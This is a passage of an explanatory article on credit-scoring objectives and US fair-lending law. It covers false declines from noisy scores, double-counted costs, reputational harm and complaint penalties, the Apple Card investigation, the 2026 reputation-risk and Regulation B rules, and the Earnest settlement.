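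The method assumes that people who fail to repay one loan would also have failed to repay another. Blattner and Nelson found that repayment of the two loans was strongly related among approved mortgage borrowers, but they could not check this for refused ones. Someone without a mortgage may have more money left for a car loan and look safer than they would have been as a homeowner. The bureau did not record refusals directly, so the study treated a person as refused if a mortgage lender had checked their credit and no new mortgage appeared within nine months. This probably included some people who had turned down an offer.

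Blattner and Nelson used this measure to test how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default. Its AUC was 7% lower for applicants from racial and ethnic minorities than for other applicants, and 9% lower for those in the bottom quarter of incomes than for the rest. They had to infer minority status from names and addresses and used the bureau's estimates of income. But a separate model of lenders' decisions gave similar results, with differences in AUC of 5% and 10%.

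Such gaps could arise because the scoring model suits the majority better, or because the data contain less information about some people. To find out which, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from the records of 364,979 applicants. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving smaller groups more weight changed the gap much. Differences in the credit files explained about half of it. Minority and low-income applicants more often had thin files (few loans or a short history), past defaults or only one type of account. Most of the remaining gap was among people with no record of default.

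A noisier score can cause false declines even if it is not biased against anyone. Suppose thin files prevent the model from distinguishing the 30 applicants in group B with a 15% risk from the 40 with a 25% risk. It gives all 70 their average risk, 20.7%. That estimate is calibrated, but the lender refuses all 70 and loses the 300 in profit it would have earned from the safer 30. Noise does not always reduce approvals, though. If the model could not distinguish anyone in group B, it would give them all a risk of 16%. The lender would then approve all 100, and its profit from the group would fall from 2,400 to 400.

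Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise for all groups would remove about half of the difference in mortgage approval rates. For minority applicants, almost half of the additional approvals would come from fewer inefficient rejections. The estimate holds everything else in the mortgage market constant, including the underlying differences in default risk. A better algorithm cannot supply the missing information, which has to come from new data, such as bank-account records, or from lenders giving more people a chance to build a credit history.

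### Counting the same margin twice

The break-even formula already includes the cost of false declines in the system's objective. When a lender refuses someone who would have repaid, it loses the 100 it would have earned, and that is the whole cost of the false decline.

Suppose a developer overlooks this. The objective credits 100 for each repaid loan and subtracts 500 for each default, and the developer adds a charge of 100 for each good applicant refused. Approving an applicant with default probability p is then worth 100(1 − p) − 500p, and refusing the same applicant is worth −100(1 − p). The system approves when

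200(1 − p) > 500p,

which means when p is below 200/700, or 28.6%. The correct cutoff is 16.7%.

Nobody in the example has a risk above 25%, so with a cutoff of 28.6% the lender approves everyone, and its profit falls from 6,800 to 3,800. Under the faulty objective, this looks like an improvement, from a score of 2,300 to 3,800. The original policy scores only 2,300 because the objective subtracts 4,500 from its profit for the 45 false declines. The 28.6% cutoff was right in the earlier case, where each good borrower brought in another 100 of later business, but here that extra 100 does not exist.

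There are two correct ways to keep the accounts:

| Accounting method | Repaid loan | Default | Good applicant refused | Cutoff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Count money earned and lost | +100 | −500 | 0 | 16.7% |
| Count only the cost of mistakes | 0 | −500 | −100 | 16.7% |
| Mix the two | +100 | −500 | −100 | 28.6% |

Elkan traces such errors to measuring costs and benefits from different starting points. An opportunity cost is a benefit given up, so it makes sense only relative to the alternative. Elkan recommends measuring gains and losses against the lender's position before the decision. A refusal is then worth zero, whether or not the applicant would have repaid.

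Elkan criticizes a cost table published with a well-known German credit data set. The table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good applicant, 5 to approving a bad one, and 0 to correct decisions. Elkan calls it erroneous because its totals do not match changes in the bank's assets. The table still gives the correct cutoff, a 16.7% probability of default, because it counts the profit lost by refusing good applicants but not the profit earned on repaid loans. The cutoff would be wrong only if an objective counted both.

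*Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021), a preprint that compares the profit and fairness of scoring methods, appears to contain this error. Its profit formula adds the return C for each good applicant approved and subtracts C for each good applicant refused. The preprint describes profit as measured against a policy of refusing everyone, so that policy should have a profit of zero, but the formula gives −C times the share of good applicants. With the preprint's value for C of 0.2664 per unit lent, refusing everyone would appear to lose 0.186 per unit if 70% of applicants would repay.

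The formula builds on an earlier measure that compares each model with a policy of approving everyone, and the subtraction may be left over from it. In that comparison, refusing a good applicant does cost C, but approving one earns nothing extra. With the preprint's figures, including an average loss on a default of 0.275 per unit lent, the correct cutoff would be about 49%, while the formula as printed implies about 66%. The formula also doubles the apparent cost of any method that refuses more good applicants, which matters in a study of how much profit a lender gives up for fairness.

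An extra charge for false declines is legitimate if it covers a loss beyond the margin on the loan. If the lender also lost other business worth 20 each time it refused an applicant who would have repaid, each of those refusals would cost it 120. The cutoff would rise to 120/620, or 19.4%, and the lender in the example would still refuse the same 60 people.

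## Reputational harm as an objective

Reputational harm is the loss a lender suffers because customers, investors or the public think worse of it, whether or not their opinion is fair. Refusing an applicant can also lose the lender business with other people. If a newspaper reports the unequal approval rates in the invented example, some customers may leave and some investors may sell their shares.

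Fines and damages are separate from reputational harm, because a lender may have to pay them for a violation the public never hears about, and it may lose customers over something legal. From the 1990s, US bank examiners could also cite "reputation risk" to criticize a bank for a customer or product that might look bad to the public, even if the bank had lost no customers and broken no law.

A lender that confuses legal costs with reputational harm can count the same cost twice. Suppose a discrimination case costs 2 million in fines and 3 million in lost business. If the legal department enters the 2 million as legal risk and the communications department enters the full 5 million as reputational harm, the system will count a loss of 7 million.

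Reputational harm is also hard to isolate in share prices. In an event study, a researcher compares the change in a company's share price after some news with the change expected from the wider market's movement. Suppose a lender's market value falls by 30 million more than expected after news of a discrimination case, and investors expect 10 million in fines and legal fees. The other 20 million may reflect lost customers, but it may also be because investors expect the lender to have to give up a profitable practice. For a small product at a large bank, ordinary movements in the share price could hide the effect altogether.

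### Turning reputation into a number or a rule

A lender can include reputational harm in the break-even calculation by subtracting the expected cost of a scandal, but scandals are too rare for it to estimate that cost well. If the lender thinks a new scoring model has a 0.1% to 1% chance of causing a scandal each year, and that the scandal would cost 2 million to 20 million, the expected cost could be anywhere from 2,000 to 200,000 a year.

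| Yearly chance of a scandal | Expected cost if the loss is 2 million | Expected cost if the loss is 20 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 200,000 |

The highest estimate is 100 times the lowest. If the new model would add 50,000 a year to profit, the lender should adopt it under the three lower estimates and reject it under the highest. The two estimates of 20,000 carry different risks, because a small lender might survive a loss of 2 million but not one of 20 million.

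The system also needs an estimate of how its decisions change the chance of a scandal, because a cost that stays the same whatever the lender does cannot affect any approval. Suppose the lender refuses 10,000 people a year and divides the expected cost equally among them. Each refusal then costs between 0.2 and 20, and the cutoff in the example lies between 16.7% and 20%. Dividing the cost equally assumes that every refusal is equally likely to start a scandal, which is doubtful because some applicants can get public attention much more easily than others.

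A lender can avoid these estimates by excluding a product or a class of customers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2025), which supervises US national banks, found many such exclusions in the policies of the nine largest. Between 2020 and 2023, most of the nine restricted finance for coal, Arctic oil and gas, and private prisons. Several restricted firearms companies, and many restricted tobacco companies. One bank singled out sectors with "heightened media, activist, or political scrutiny". These policies mainly concerned businesses, but a consumer lender could program a similar rule into its software, such as never offering high-interest loans. But an exclusion treats every customer in the class alike, however safe they are.

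Another option is to alert staff when complaints or bad press reach a set level, which doesn't require estimating how much a scandal would cost. Some of the banks in the OCC's review required extra scrutiny of customers who had attracted negative media coverage, and one applied it to customers facing demonstrations or strikes. A consumer lender might instead pause a scoring model if complaints per thousand refusals doubled.

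Finally, a lender can give a committee a veto. A committee can consider circumstances that no formula covers, but it cannot review thousands of automated decisions a day, so it is better suited to new products, policies and large customers. Its decisions may depend on who sits on it. According to *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026), the OCC's later report found that the nine banks "largely lacked clear and measurable standards" for assessing reputation risk.

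### The Apple Card case

In August 2019 Apple launched a credit card in partnership with Goldman Sachs, whose New York bank made the lending decisions. On 7 November the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the card's algorithm had given him 20 times the credit limit of his wife, Jamie Hansson. They filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally share property. She also had the higher credit score, according to Telford (2019) in *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs*. Customer service staff told the couple there was no discrimination and attributed the difference to the algorithm.

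Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his own limit was ten times his wife's, and dozens of others described similar experiences. Two days after Hansson's first tweet, New York's financial regulator announced an investigation. Goldman denied that it based decisions on gender and said that members of one family could receive very different offers because it assessed each person's income and creditworthiness separately. Within days it reviewed both couples' files and raised the two women's limits to match their husbands'. It also scrapped a rule that made new cardholders wait six months before appealing.

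The New York State Department of Financial Services published its findings 16 months later in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It had examined data from the card's launch to the first complaints, covering nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Using regression analysis, which compares people while holding other recorded factors constant, it found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of disparate treatment or unlawful disparate impact. Goldman could also explain its decision about each person who had complained to the Department, citing factors such as income, debts and missed payments.

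Lenders look at each person's own credit record, but many of the couples believed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same terms. The spouses' records often differed. Sometimes only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other only one. Apple Card did not allow a cardholder to add a spouse as an authorized user, so both had to apply and could see that their terms differed.

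The Department did criticize the card's customer service and lack of transparency. Federal law required an explanation for a refusal but not for a low credit limit, so many dissatisfied cardholders never received one. Goldman was under pressure to meet a launch date and seemed unprepared for customers surprised by their terms. The companies later explained on the card's website how they set those terms. In June 2020 they started a programme to help refused applicants improve their credit records. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by the time of the report, and nearly 5,000 of them had received a card.

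Goldman faced a public scandal, a long investigation and pressure to change its policies, even though the Department found no unlawful discrimination. A lender that estimated its reputational harm from its legal risk would have missed this danger. Goldman already had a programme to check its model's compliance with fair-lending law, but that did not help customers understand their credit limits. The Department thought better explanations and a faster appeal could have prevented some of the confusion.

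The findings don't show that women and men had equal access to credit. Comparing people with equivalent credit records cannot show whether women have weaker records because, for example, only their husbands' names are on the mortgage. The Department described unequal access to credit as a systemic problem and called for stronger laws against discrimination in lending.

### Reducing complaints instead of wrongful refusals

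Almost everyone who complained to the Department did so because their past experience with credit had led them to expect better. People who are used to being refused may be less likely to complain. If so, a lender that uses complaints to measure reputational harm will learn most about applicants who already have good access to credit.

This can distort an automated system. Suppose that in the invented example, one in five refused applicants in group A complains, compared with one in 40 in group B. The lender refuses 20 people in group A and 40 in group B, so it expects four complaints from group A and one from group B. A developer subtracts 300 from the system's objective for each expected complaint. The system predicts who will complain from data that differ sharply between the groups.

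Refusing a group A applicant with a 25% risk of default now costs 0.2 × 300, or 60. That is more than the 50 the lender would expect to lose on the loan, so the system approves the applicant. Refusing an equally risky applicant in group B costs only 7.5, so the system still refuses that applicant.

| Result | Without the complaint penalty | With the complaint penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approvals in group A | 80 | 100 |
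| Approvals in group B | 60 | 60 |
| Expected complaints | 5 | 1 |
| False declines in group A | 15 | 0 |
| False declines in group B | 30 | 30 |
| Expected profit from the loans | 6,800 | 5,800 |

Complaints fall by 80%, but the approval gap doubles from 20 to 40 percentage points. All the remaining false declines are in group B. The developer wanted fewer people to have reason to complain, but the system lends to those most likely to complain, even when they are no less likely to default than the people it refuses. The lender could also reduce the penalty by making its complaint form harder to find.

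Complaints can still alert a lender to a fault in its system, but a low number of complaints is weak evidence that its refusals are correct. The lender should therefore also check a random sample of all refusals, disputed or not. Any correction should extend to everyone affected by the same fault. In the Apple Card case, raising the limits of two women whose husbands had publicised their cases did nothing for other cardholders, whereas scrapping the six-month wait helped anyone who wanted to appeal.

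### Lawful customers refused because of publicity

Fear of bad publicity can also lead lenders to refuse customers who would repay and have done nothing illegal. In the United States, such refusals have become part of a political dispute over "debanking", which means closing people's accounts or denying them financial services, especially because of their views or line of business. In August 2025, President Trump, who accuses large banks of debanking conservatives, ordered regulators to investigate.

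In October 2026 the OCC published the results of its review of nearly 100,000 complaints and 420,000 pages of documents. Brown reports that PNC declined a line of credit to a media company in 2021 after employees objected to its owners' conservative views. Capital One turned away both a gun-rights organization and groups that supported abortion rights. JPMorgan Chase repeatedly declined to provide commercial services to a conservative retailer, and employees later removed references to the retailer's politics from the bank's records. These cases suggest that staff sometimes treated their own disapproval as a risk to the bank.

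The OCC could not establish how common such decisions were or how much they harmed customers. Not every case showed that politics was the reason for a refusal. TD Bank discussed an anti-immigration group's views when it considered the group for a pandemic relief loan, but the group withdrew because it didn't qualify. Banks must also check customers for signs of financial crime, which can be a legitimate reason to refuse them. The OCC accepts this but warns that banks can use concerns about financial crime as a pretext.

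Experts cited in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) saw political motives behind the OCC's review and argued that reputation risk is real. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC Issues Preliminary Findings on Its Supervisory Review of Large Banks* (2025) notes that the agency had not examined whether regulators had pressed banks to impose the restrictions.

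In research that the OCC and FDIC cite in the Federal Register (2026), Sachdeva and colleagues studied a campaign in which regulators raised reputational concerns with a few banks. The banks may have reduced lending to companies that officials considered controversial or ended relationships with them, but the companies found credit on similar terms elsewhere. The OCC infers that the companies still bore the cost of finding a new lender, and that the harm might have been greater if more banks had been pressured. By the same reasoning, automated systems could do more harm if many lenders refused customers because of the same news reports.

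### The rule on reputation risk

Since 9 June 2026, a rule has barred the OCC and the FDIC from criticizing a bank or taking action against it on the basis of reputation risk. The ban covers even informal spoken criticism. The agencies may not encourage a bank to close an account because of the customer's political or religious views, or solely because the customer is in a lawful but politically unpopular business.

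The rule defines reputation risk as any risk that something a bank does, or fails to do, will make the public think worse of it for reasons not clearly and directly connected to its finances or operations. So examiners can still act if the public fears that a bank is insolvent or that a cyberattack will interrupt its services.

The agencies' main reason is that examiners cannot reliably predict how the public will react to a bank's decisions, or how that reaction will affect its finances. The agencies could not explain clearly how a bank should measure the risk, and they add that banks have been unable to measure it in their own programmes. This is also evidence against relying on a precise expected cost of reputational harm in an automated system. The agencies also argue that vague standards let examiners act on their personal views, that banks lost profitable customers as a result, and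 that ordinary supervision already covers most of the ways a damaged reputation can hurt a bank.

Over roughly the past decade, about 17% of the OCC's "matters requiring attention", its notices of problems that a bank must fix, listed reputation as a primary or secondary concern, but only about 1% listed it as the primary concern. The OCC found that its reputation ratings did not help predict bank failures once it accounted for its standard ratings of banks' condition. It also used software to score the notices' language for subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 1. Notices that mentioned reputation averaged 0.43, compared with 0.33 for the rest.

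This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the agencies draw. The software scores wording, which is little evidence of whether an examiner's judgement was sound. Predicting failures is also a demanding test, because a scandal can cost a bank millions without threatening its survival. If reputational damage has already reduced a bank's earnings, the standard ratings may also reflect that damage. The OCC acknowledges that no such analysis could completely remove concerns about the change.

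Some opponents of the rule argued that reputational damage had caused the bank failures of spring 2023. The agencies replied that the public had lost confidence in those banks' finances, which falls outside the rule's definition of reputation risk. Another commenter objected that the distinction makes no sense because reputation always affects a bank's finances. The agencies' claim that reputation risk does not materially harm banks is easier to defend because their definition excludes the clearest cases of harm. But the definition still covers many other cases, such as an outcry over a controversial customer, and the agencies have seen no evidence that such risk was the main reason a bank became unsafe.

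Others feared that examiners would lose an early warning of discriminatory or predatory practices. The agencies answered that these practices remain illegal and that examiners will keep looking for them. This is less reassuring about conduct that is harmful but legal. If a national bank faced an outcry like the one over Apple Card, an OCC examiner could still investigate discrimination but could not criticize the bank merely because the public was angry.

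The Federal Reserve stopped using reputation risk in its bank examinations in June 2025. In February 2026, it proposed making the change binding (Federal Reserve Board, *Following earlier actions to remove reputation risk from its supervision of banks*, 2026). The measure was still a proposal in June 2026 (Federal Reserve Board, *Regulatory Developments*).

The OCC and FDIC rule on reputation risk binds only the two agencies and "does not impose requirements or obligations on supervised institutions", according to the FDIC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026). Some commenters wanted the rule to stop banks from refusing customers on their own initiative over reputational concerns, but the agencies said this was outside its scope. A bank may therefore still include reputational harm in its objective, as long as it complies with discrimination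 law and other rules.

A national bank that refuses a lawful business to protect its image may nevertheless get into trouble with its regulator, the OCC. The OCC considers "politicized or unlawful debanking" when it decides on licence applications and rates banks under the Community Reinvestment Act. When the agencies adopted the rule, the head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, said that neither banks nor regulators should restrict access because of political or religious beliefs or lawful business activities (OCC, 2026). In October Gould said the agency was considering further changes to its rules and supervision.

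## What fair-lending law requires of a model

Two federal statutes prohibit discrimination in US lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers almost all credit, to businesses as well as consumers. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other loans that are secured by a home or used to buy or improve one. Mortgage applicants can invoke both acts, while applicants for credit cards or car loans can invoke only the first, plus any state law. Both acts prohibit discrimination based on race, colour, religion, national origin and sex. The credit act adds marital status, age, income from public assistance and the past exercise of consumer-credit rights. The housing act adds disability and family status.

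### Equal treatment and proxies

Everyone agrees that both acts prohibit disparate treatment. A lender may not use a protected characteristic as an input to its model, set a separate cutoff for each group, or let staff override the model more readily for one group. In the invented example, the lender could not use membership of group B even if it helped to predict default. The credit act makes a few exceptions. For instance, a statistically sound scoring system may use age as long as old age does not count against an applicant.

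A model that never sees a protected characteristic can still sort people by it, because another variable may stand in for the missing one. In the example, 11% of all group A applicants would default, compared with 16% of group B. Suppose a crude model knows only which side of town each applicant lives on. Eighty people in group B live in the east, but only 20 in group A do, and within each group address has nothing to do with repayment. The average risk in the east is then

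0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 11% = 15%,

and in the west it is 12%. The model rates every easterner as three points riskier, although all it has picked up from the address is the applicant's probable group. A variable that works in this way is a proxy.

Real variables are rarely so clear-cut. Income differs between groups, but it also affects whether people can repay. One useful test is whether a variable still predicts default among people in the same group. Address would fail that test here. But the lender needs to know each person's group to run the test, and Regulation B, which implements the credit act, bars it from asking about race for most loans other than mortgages. Lenders therefore often estimate race from names and addresses, as Blattner and Nelson did.

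A lender that chooses a proxy in order to exclude a group commits disparate treatment. If its model learned to use the same variable from the data and nobody intended the result, only disparate impact would apply.

### The three steps of an impact claim

The disparate impact doctrine began in employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose diploma and test requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and had not been shown to relate to job performance. Regulation B applied the same idea to credit, as the "effects test", from 1977 until July 2026. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact.

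A claimant first has to show a disparity and identify the practice that causes it, because under *Inclusive Communities* a statistical gap alone is not enough. In the example, the lender approves 80 people in group A and 60 in group B, and the cause is a single cutoff applied to everyone. To assess its own exposure, a lender therefore needs to trace the gap to particular inputs, rules or cutoffs. This is fairly easy with a ten-variable scorecard and much harder with a model built from thousands of decision trees.

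The lender can then justify the practice, usually by showing that it measures creditworthiness. The old commentary to Regulation B illustrated this with a minimum income for an overdraft line. Such a rule might exclude more women and minority applicants, but it would probably be lawful if income had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness for that amount of credit. To justify a model, a lender needs evidence that its inputs predict repayment of the loan in question and that the cutoff reflects real losses. The lender in the example has such evidence, because its scores are accurate and its cutoff is the break-even point. A lender that trained its model on early default when it cared about long-run profit would have a weaker case. Coots and colleagues disagree with Gillis about whether profit unrelated to credit risk can be a justification at all.

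Even a justified practice is unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. Approving everyone would not count as such an alternative, because it would cut the lender's profit from 6,800 to 3,800. But suppose rent records show that, of the 40 people the lender refuses in group B, 20 have a 10% risk and 20 have a 40% risk, and the records add nothing new about group A. Approving the safer 20 would add 800 to expected profit and raise group B's approvals from 60 to 80. A lender that knew about the rent records and ignored them would struggle to defend its refusals.

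The three steps also allocate the burden of proof. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) set out such a test for housing in 2013, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). It required the claimant to prove that a better alternative existed. That burden is heavy when the model is secret, since an outsider can hardly show how a different version would have performed.

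### When reducing a disparity requires attention to race

The lender could also equalize approvals by accepting 20 of the 40 group B applicants with a 25% risk. It would still refuse 20 equally risky people in group A, so this would be disparate treatment, and it would cost 1,000 in expected profit. Using the rent records produces the same approval rates with one rule for everyone. But the lender may have looked for those records only because it noticed the gap in approvals, which it could do only by sorting applicants into groups.

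The Supreme Court's closest guidance on this comes from *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. It also said that an employer designing a test may consider how to give everyone a fair opportunity. By analogy, a lender that compares several models before launch faces less legal risk than one that changes decisions after seeing who passed. *Ricci* is an employment case, though, and courts may not apply it to credit.

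In December 2025 New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule that covers home lending. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the mortgage industry's trade group sued on 3 September 2026. The group claims that a challenger can rely on national or census figures instead of the lender's own applicants, need not show that the gap is statistically meaningful, and can leave the lender to prove that no less discriminatory option existed. It argues that lenders' safest response would be to make race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. No judge had ruled when Romero wrote. If the group describes the rule correctly, its complaint about census figures has some merit, because a lender's model controls whom it approves but not who applies. Its claim that race-conscious decisions are the safest response is weaker,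 since a lender can also defend itself by showing that its criteria predict default and that it looked for alternatives.

### The rule of April 2026

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, removes the effects test from Regulation B and states that the Act does not cover disparate impact. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts programmes that lend to disadvantaged groups. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its November 2025 proposal without substantive change.

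The CFPB bases its case on the text of the credit act, which makes it unlawful to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" a listed characteristic. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court gave central importance to words in the housing act that forbid a seller or landlord to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. Those words concern the consequences of an action, and the CFPB finds nothing like them in the credit act. The Federal Reserve Board relied on congressional committee reports when it wrote the effects test into Regulation B, but the CFPB argues that such reports cannot make up for missing text.

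Opponents answer that the Supreme Court had used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs* only a few years earlier. A 1976 Senate report said that courts could look at the effects of a creditor's practices, and cited *Griggs* as a guide. The act also makes intent a factor in setting punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replies that intent comes in degrees, including recklessness.

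Section 805 of the housing act is the most awkward provision for the CFPB. Its ban on discrimination in home lending is worded much like the credit act's and also lacks the phrase "otherwise make unavailable", yet the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB points out that the same section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race and the other protected characteristics, an exemption that would be pointless unless a neutral factor could create liability. The credit act's exemptions, by contrast, excuse only conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as asking about age. This is a serious reply, but it relies heavily on an exemption that, as the CFPB acknowledges, Congress added well after it enacted section 805.

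Precedent slightly favours the opponents. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found, without analysing the credit act's text, that it covers disparate impact, and two more have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the first two decisions on other grounds and has never ruled on the question. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts interpret statutes without deferring to the responsible agency. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

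The two sides also disagree about how the doctrine affects lenders. The CFPB fears that it pushes them to balance outcomes by race, which could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Opponents of the agency's proposal say it gave no example of this happening. They add that approving one applicant does not require rejecting another, which is true of the lender in the example as long as it has enough money to lend. They consider the doctrine especially important for AI models, where intent is hard to prove. The CFPB answers that liability for unintended effects would burden AI developers and could prevent lenders from using AI to expand access to credit.

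Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion violates the credit act only if it functions as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. If the crude model in the example had learned the link between address and default on its own, and nobody had kept the variable because of its effect on group B, the CFPB would see no violation.

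The word "advantaging" creates a second problem. On a strict reading, a developer who adds rent records to approve more people in group B might be using a proxy to favour them. The better reading is probably that rent records are not a proxy, because they predict repayment within group B, but the CFPB has left this uncertain. Lenders asked it to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance. It declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation, but it did not prohibit the practice.

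### Special purpose credit programmes

The credit act contains one explicit exception to equal treatment, the special purpose credit programme, which may limit its loans to people who share a characteristic such as race or sex in order to meet a special social need. A commercial lender used to need a written plan and evidence that, under its usual standards, these people would probably not get such credit or would get it on worse terms. In the example, the lender could have set up a programme for group B applicants who narrowly missed the cutoff, and openly considered their group membership.

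Commercial lenders may no longer base these programmes on race, colour, national origin or sex. They may still use religion, marital status, age or public-assistance income, but the written plan must show evidence of the need and explain why a programme that ignored the characteristic could not meet it. The people served must be unable to get the credit at all under the lender's actual standards, so being offered worse terms no longer qualifies them. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the lender must also have evidence for each participant, and the conditions together make such programmes practically impossible. NCLC opposes the rule and represents plaintiffs against it, but the conditions do look hard to meet in an automated system, which would need a documented reason for each borrower. Programmes run by non-profits or expressly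 authorized by law keep their exemption. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the CFPB also withdrew its guidance on designing these programmes.

### The lawsuits against the rule

Two non-profit groups and two private consultancies filed the first challenge to the rule in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they argue that the rule is arbitrary, conflicts with the statute and was adopted without following proper procedure, and that the CFPB's acting director was not validly appointed. The consultancies have a commercial stake. One supplies statistical analysis to financial institutions and the other develops software (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026). The plaintiffs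 did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues.

On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League, a civil rights organization, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second case in the federal court in Massachusetts. According to NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), they are challenging all three changes: the end of disparate impact, the narrower ban on discouragement, and the limits on special purpose programmes. By early December neither court appeared to have decided its case, and the rule remained in force. A decision on procedural grounds could restore the old regulation without settling whether the credit act covers disparate impact.

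### The law that still applies

For now, the rule ends the CFPB's own enforcement of the disparate-impact doctrine under the credit act. A refused applicant can still sue under the act for disparate impact, but would have to persuade a judge that the CFPB has misread the statute.

Home loans are in a different position, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision binds every lower court. HUD (2026) proposed in January to remove its disparate-impact rules and leave the doctrine to the courts, but no final rule appears to have followed. In a comment opposing the proposal, the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, wrote that HUD had already announced it would not enforce disparate-impact claims (NFHA (2026)). Borrowers can still bring these claims themselves, even if HUD repeals its rules.

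State law matters most for cards, car loans and personal loans. Almost every state has a law against credit discrimination, and some of these laws cover disparate impact. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. Fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance issued on 17 September that they would keep enforcing civil rights law, including in lending (NFHA (2026)).

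| Law | Loans covered | Does it cover disparate impact? | Time limit for a private suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Almost all | Disputed | Five years |
| Fair Housing Act | Home loans | Yes | Two years |
| State law | Varies | In some states | Varies |

### The Earnest settlement

Massachusetts has applied state law to a lender's models. Earnest, a student-loan company, agreed to pay the state $2.5 million in a settlement announced on 10 July 2025 (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. The details come from the settlement document, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*.

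Earnest's model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard. Staff chose its variables and weights based on what they thought would predict default. Until September 2017, one variable was the cohort default rate, a federal measure of the average rate of loan defaults at each college. Two applicants with the same income and payment record could receive different scores because of how other people from their colleges had repaid. The state alleged that the variable penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, affecting both approvals and loan terms.

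A second allegation concerned a rule outside the scoring model. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents (green card holders). It applied the rule before applicants had submitted a full application, so it never assessed whether the people it refused could repay. The state said this risked discrimination by national origin.

The third issue was staff judgement. Until 2018 underwriters could override the model's decisions and prices. Written policy required senior approval for this, but Earnest had no practice of recording the underwriters' reasons. An underwriter could, for example, give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Automating such decisions would make them consistent but no fairer. According to the state, Earnest later designed a model for new student loans at least partly to replicate them.

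The state also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. Its policy required written certification that each new criterion complied with fair-lending law, but the compliance officer never received one. Some refusal notices gave the wrong reason because the right one was missing from a drop-down menu.

Besides the payment, Earnest agreed to:

- stop using the cohort default rate and school rank in any model;
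- drop the green-card rule and make sure no later model reproduces it;
- test its models and automatic refusal rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from staff;
- use interpretable models for underwriting and check that each refusal notice gives accurate reasons;
- keep records of its automated decisions for four years;
- review its compliance, correct any failures and then send the state annual reports for three years.

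The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office did not publish the size of the racial disparity or say whether the cohort default rate predicted default. The settlement therefore doesn't show how the variable would have fared at the second step of an impact claim, or whether a court would have accepted a complaint about a variable Earnest had dropped nearly eight years earlier. Some of the legal reasoning is also less secure than it was in 2025. The state argued partly that Earnest had broken Massachusetts consumer-protection law by violating the federal credit act, which the CFPB now says does not cover disparate impact. But the state also called the use of the variable unfair in its own right, and that argument does not depend on the federal rule.

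### What limit to encode while the law is disputed

Under the credit act, an applicant refused in December 2026 can sue until December 2031. By then a court may have struck down the new rule, or a later administration may have replaced it. The act protects lenders from liability under it for anything they do in good faith in line with an official CFPB rule, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. Damages under the act are therefore less likely than the five-year limit suggests. But this defence does not cover claims under the Fair Housing Act or state law, and it is little help with refusals made before 21 July 2026, when Regulation B still included the effects test.

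Some limits should be absolute because they apply whatever the courts decide. The system should use one formula and one cutoff for everyone. It should exclude protected characteristics, except where their use is permitted, as with age, and it should exclude deliberate proxies for them. The same limits should apply to automatic refusal rules and staff overrides.

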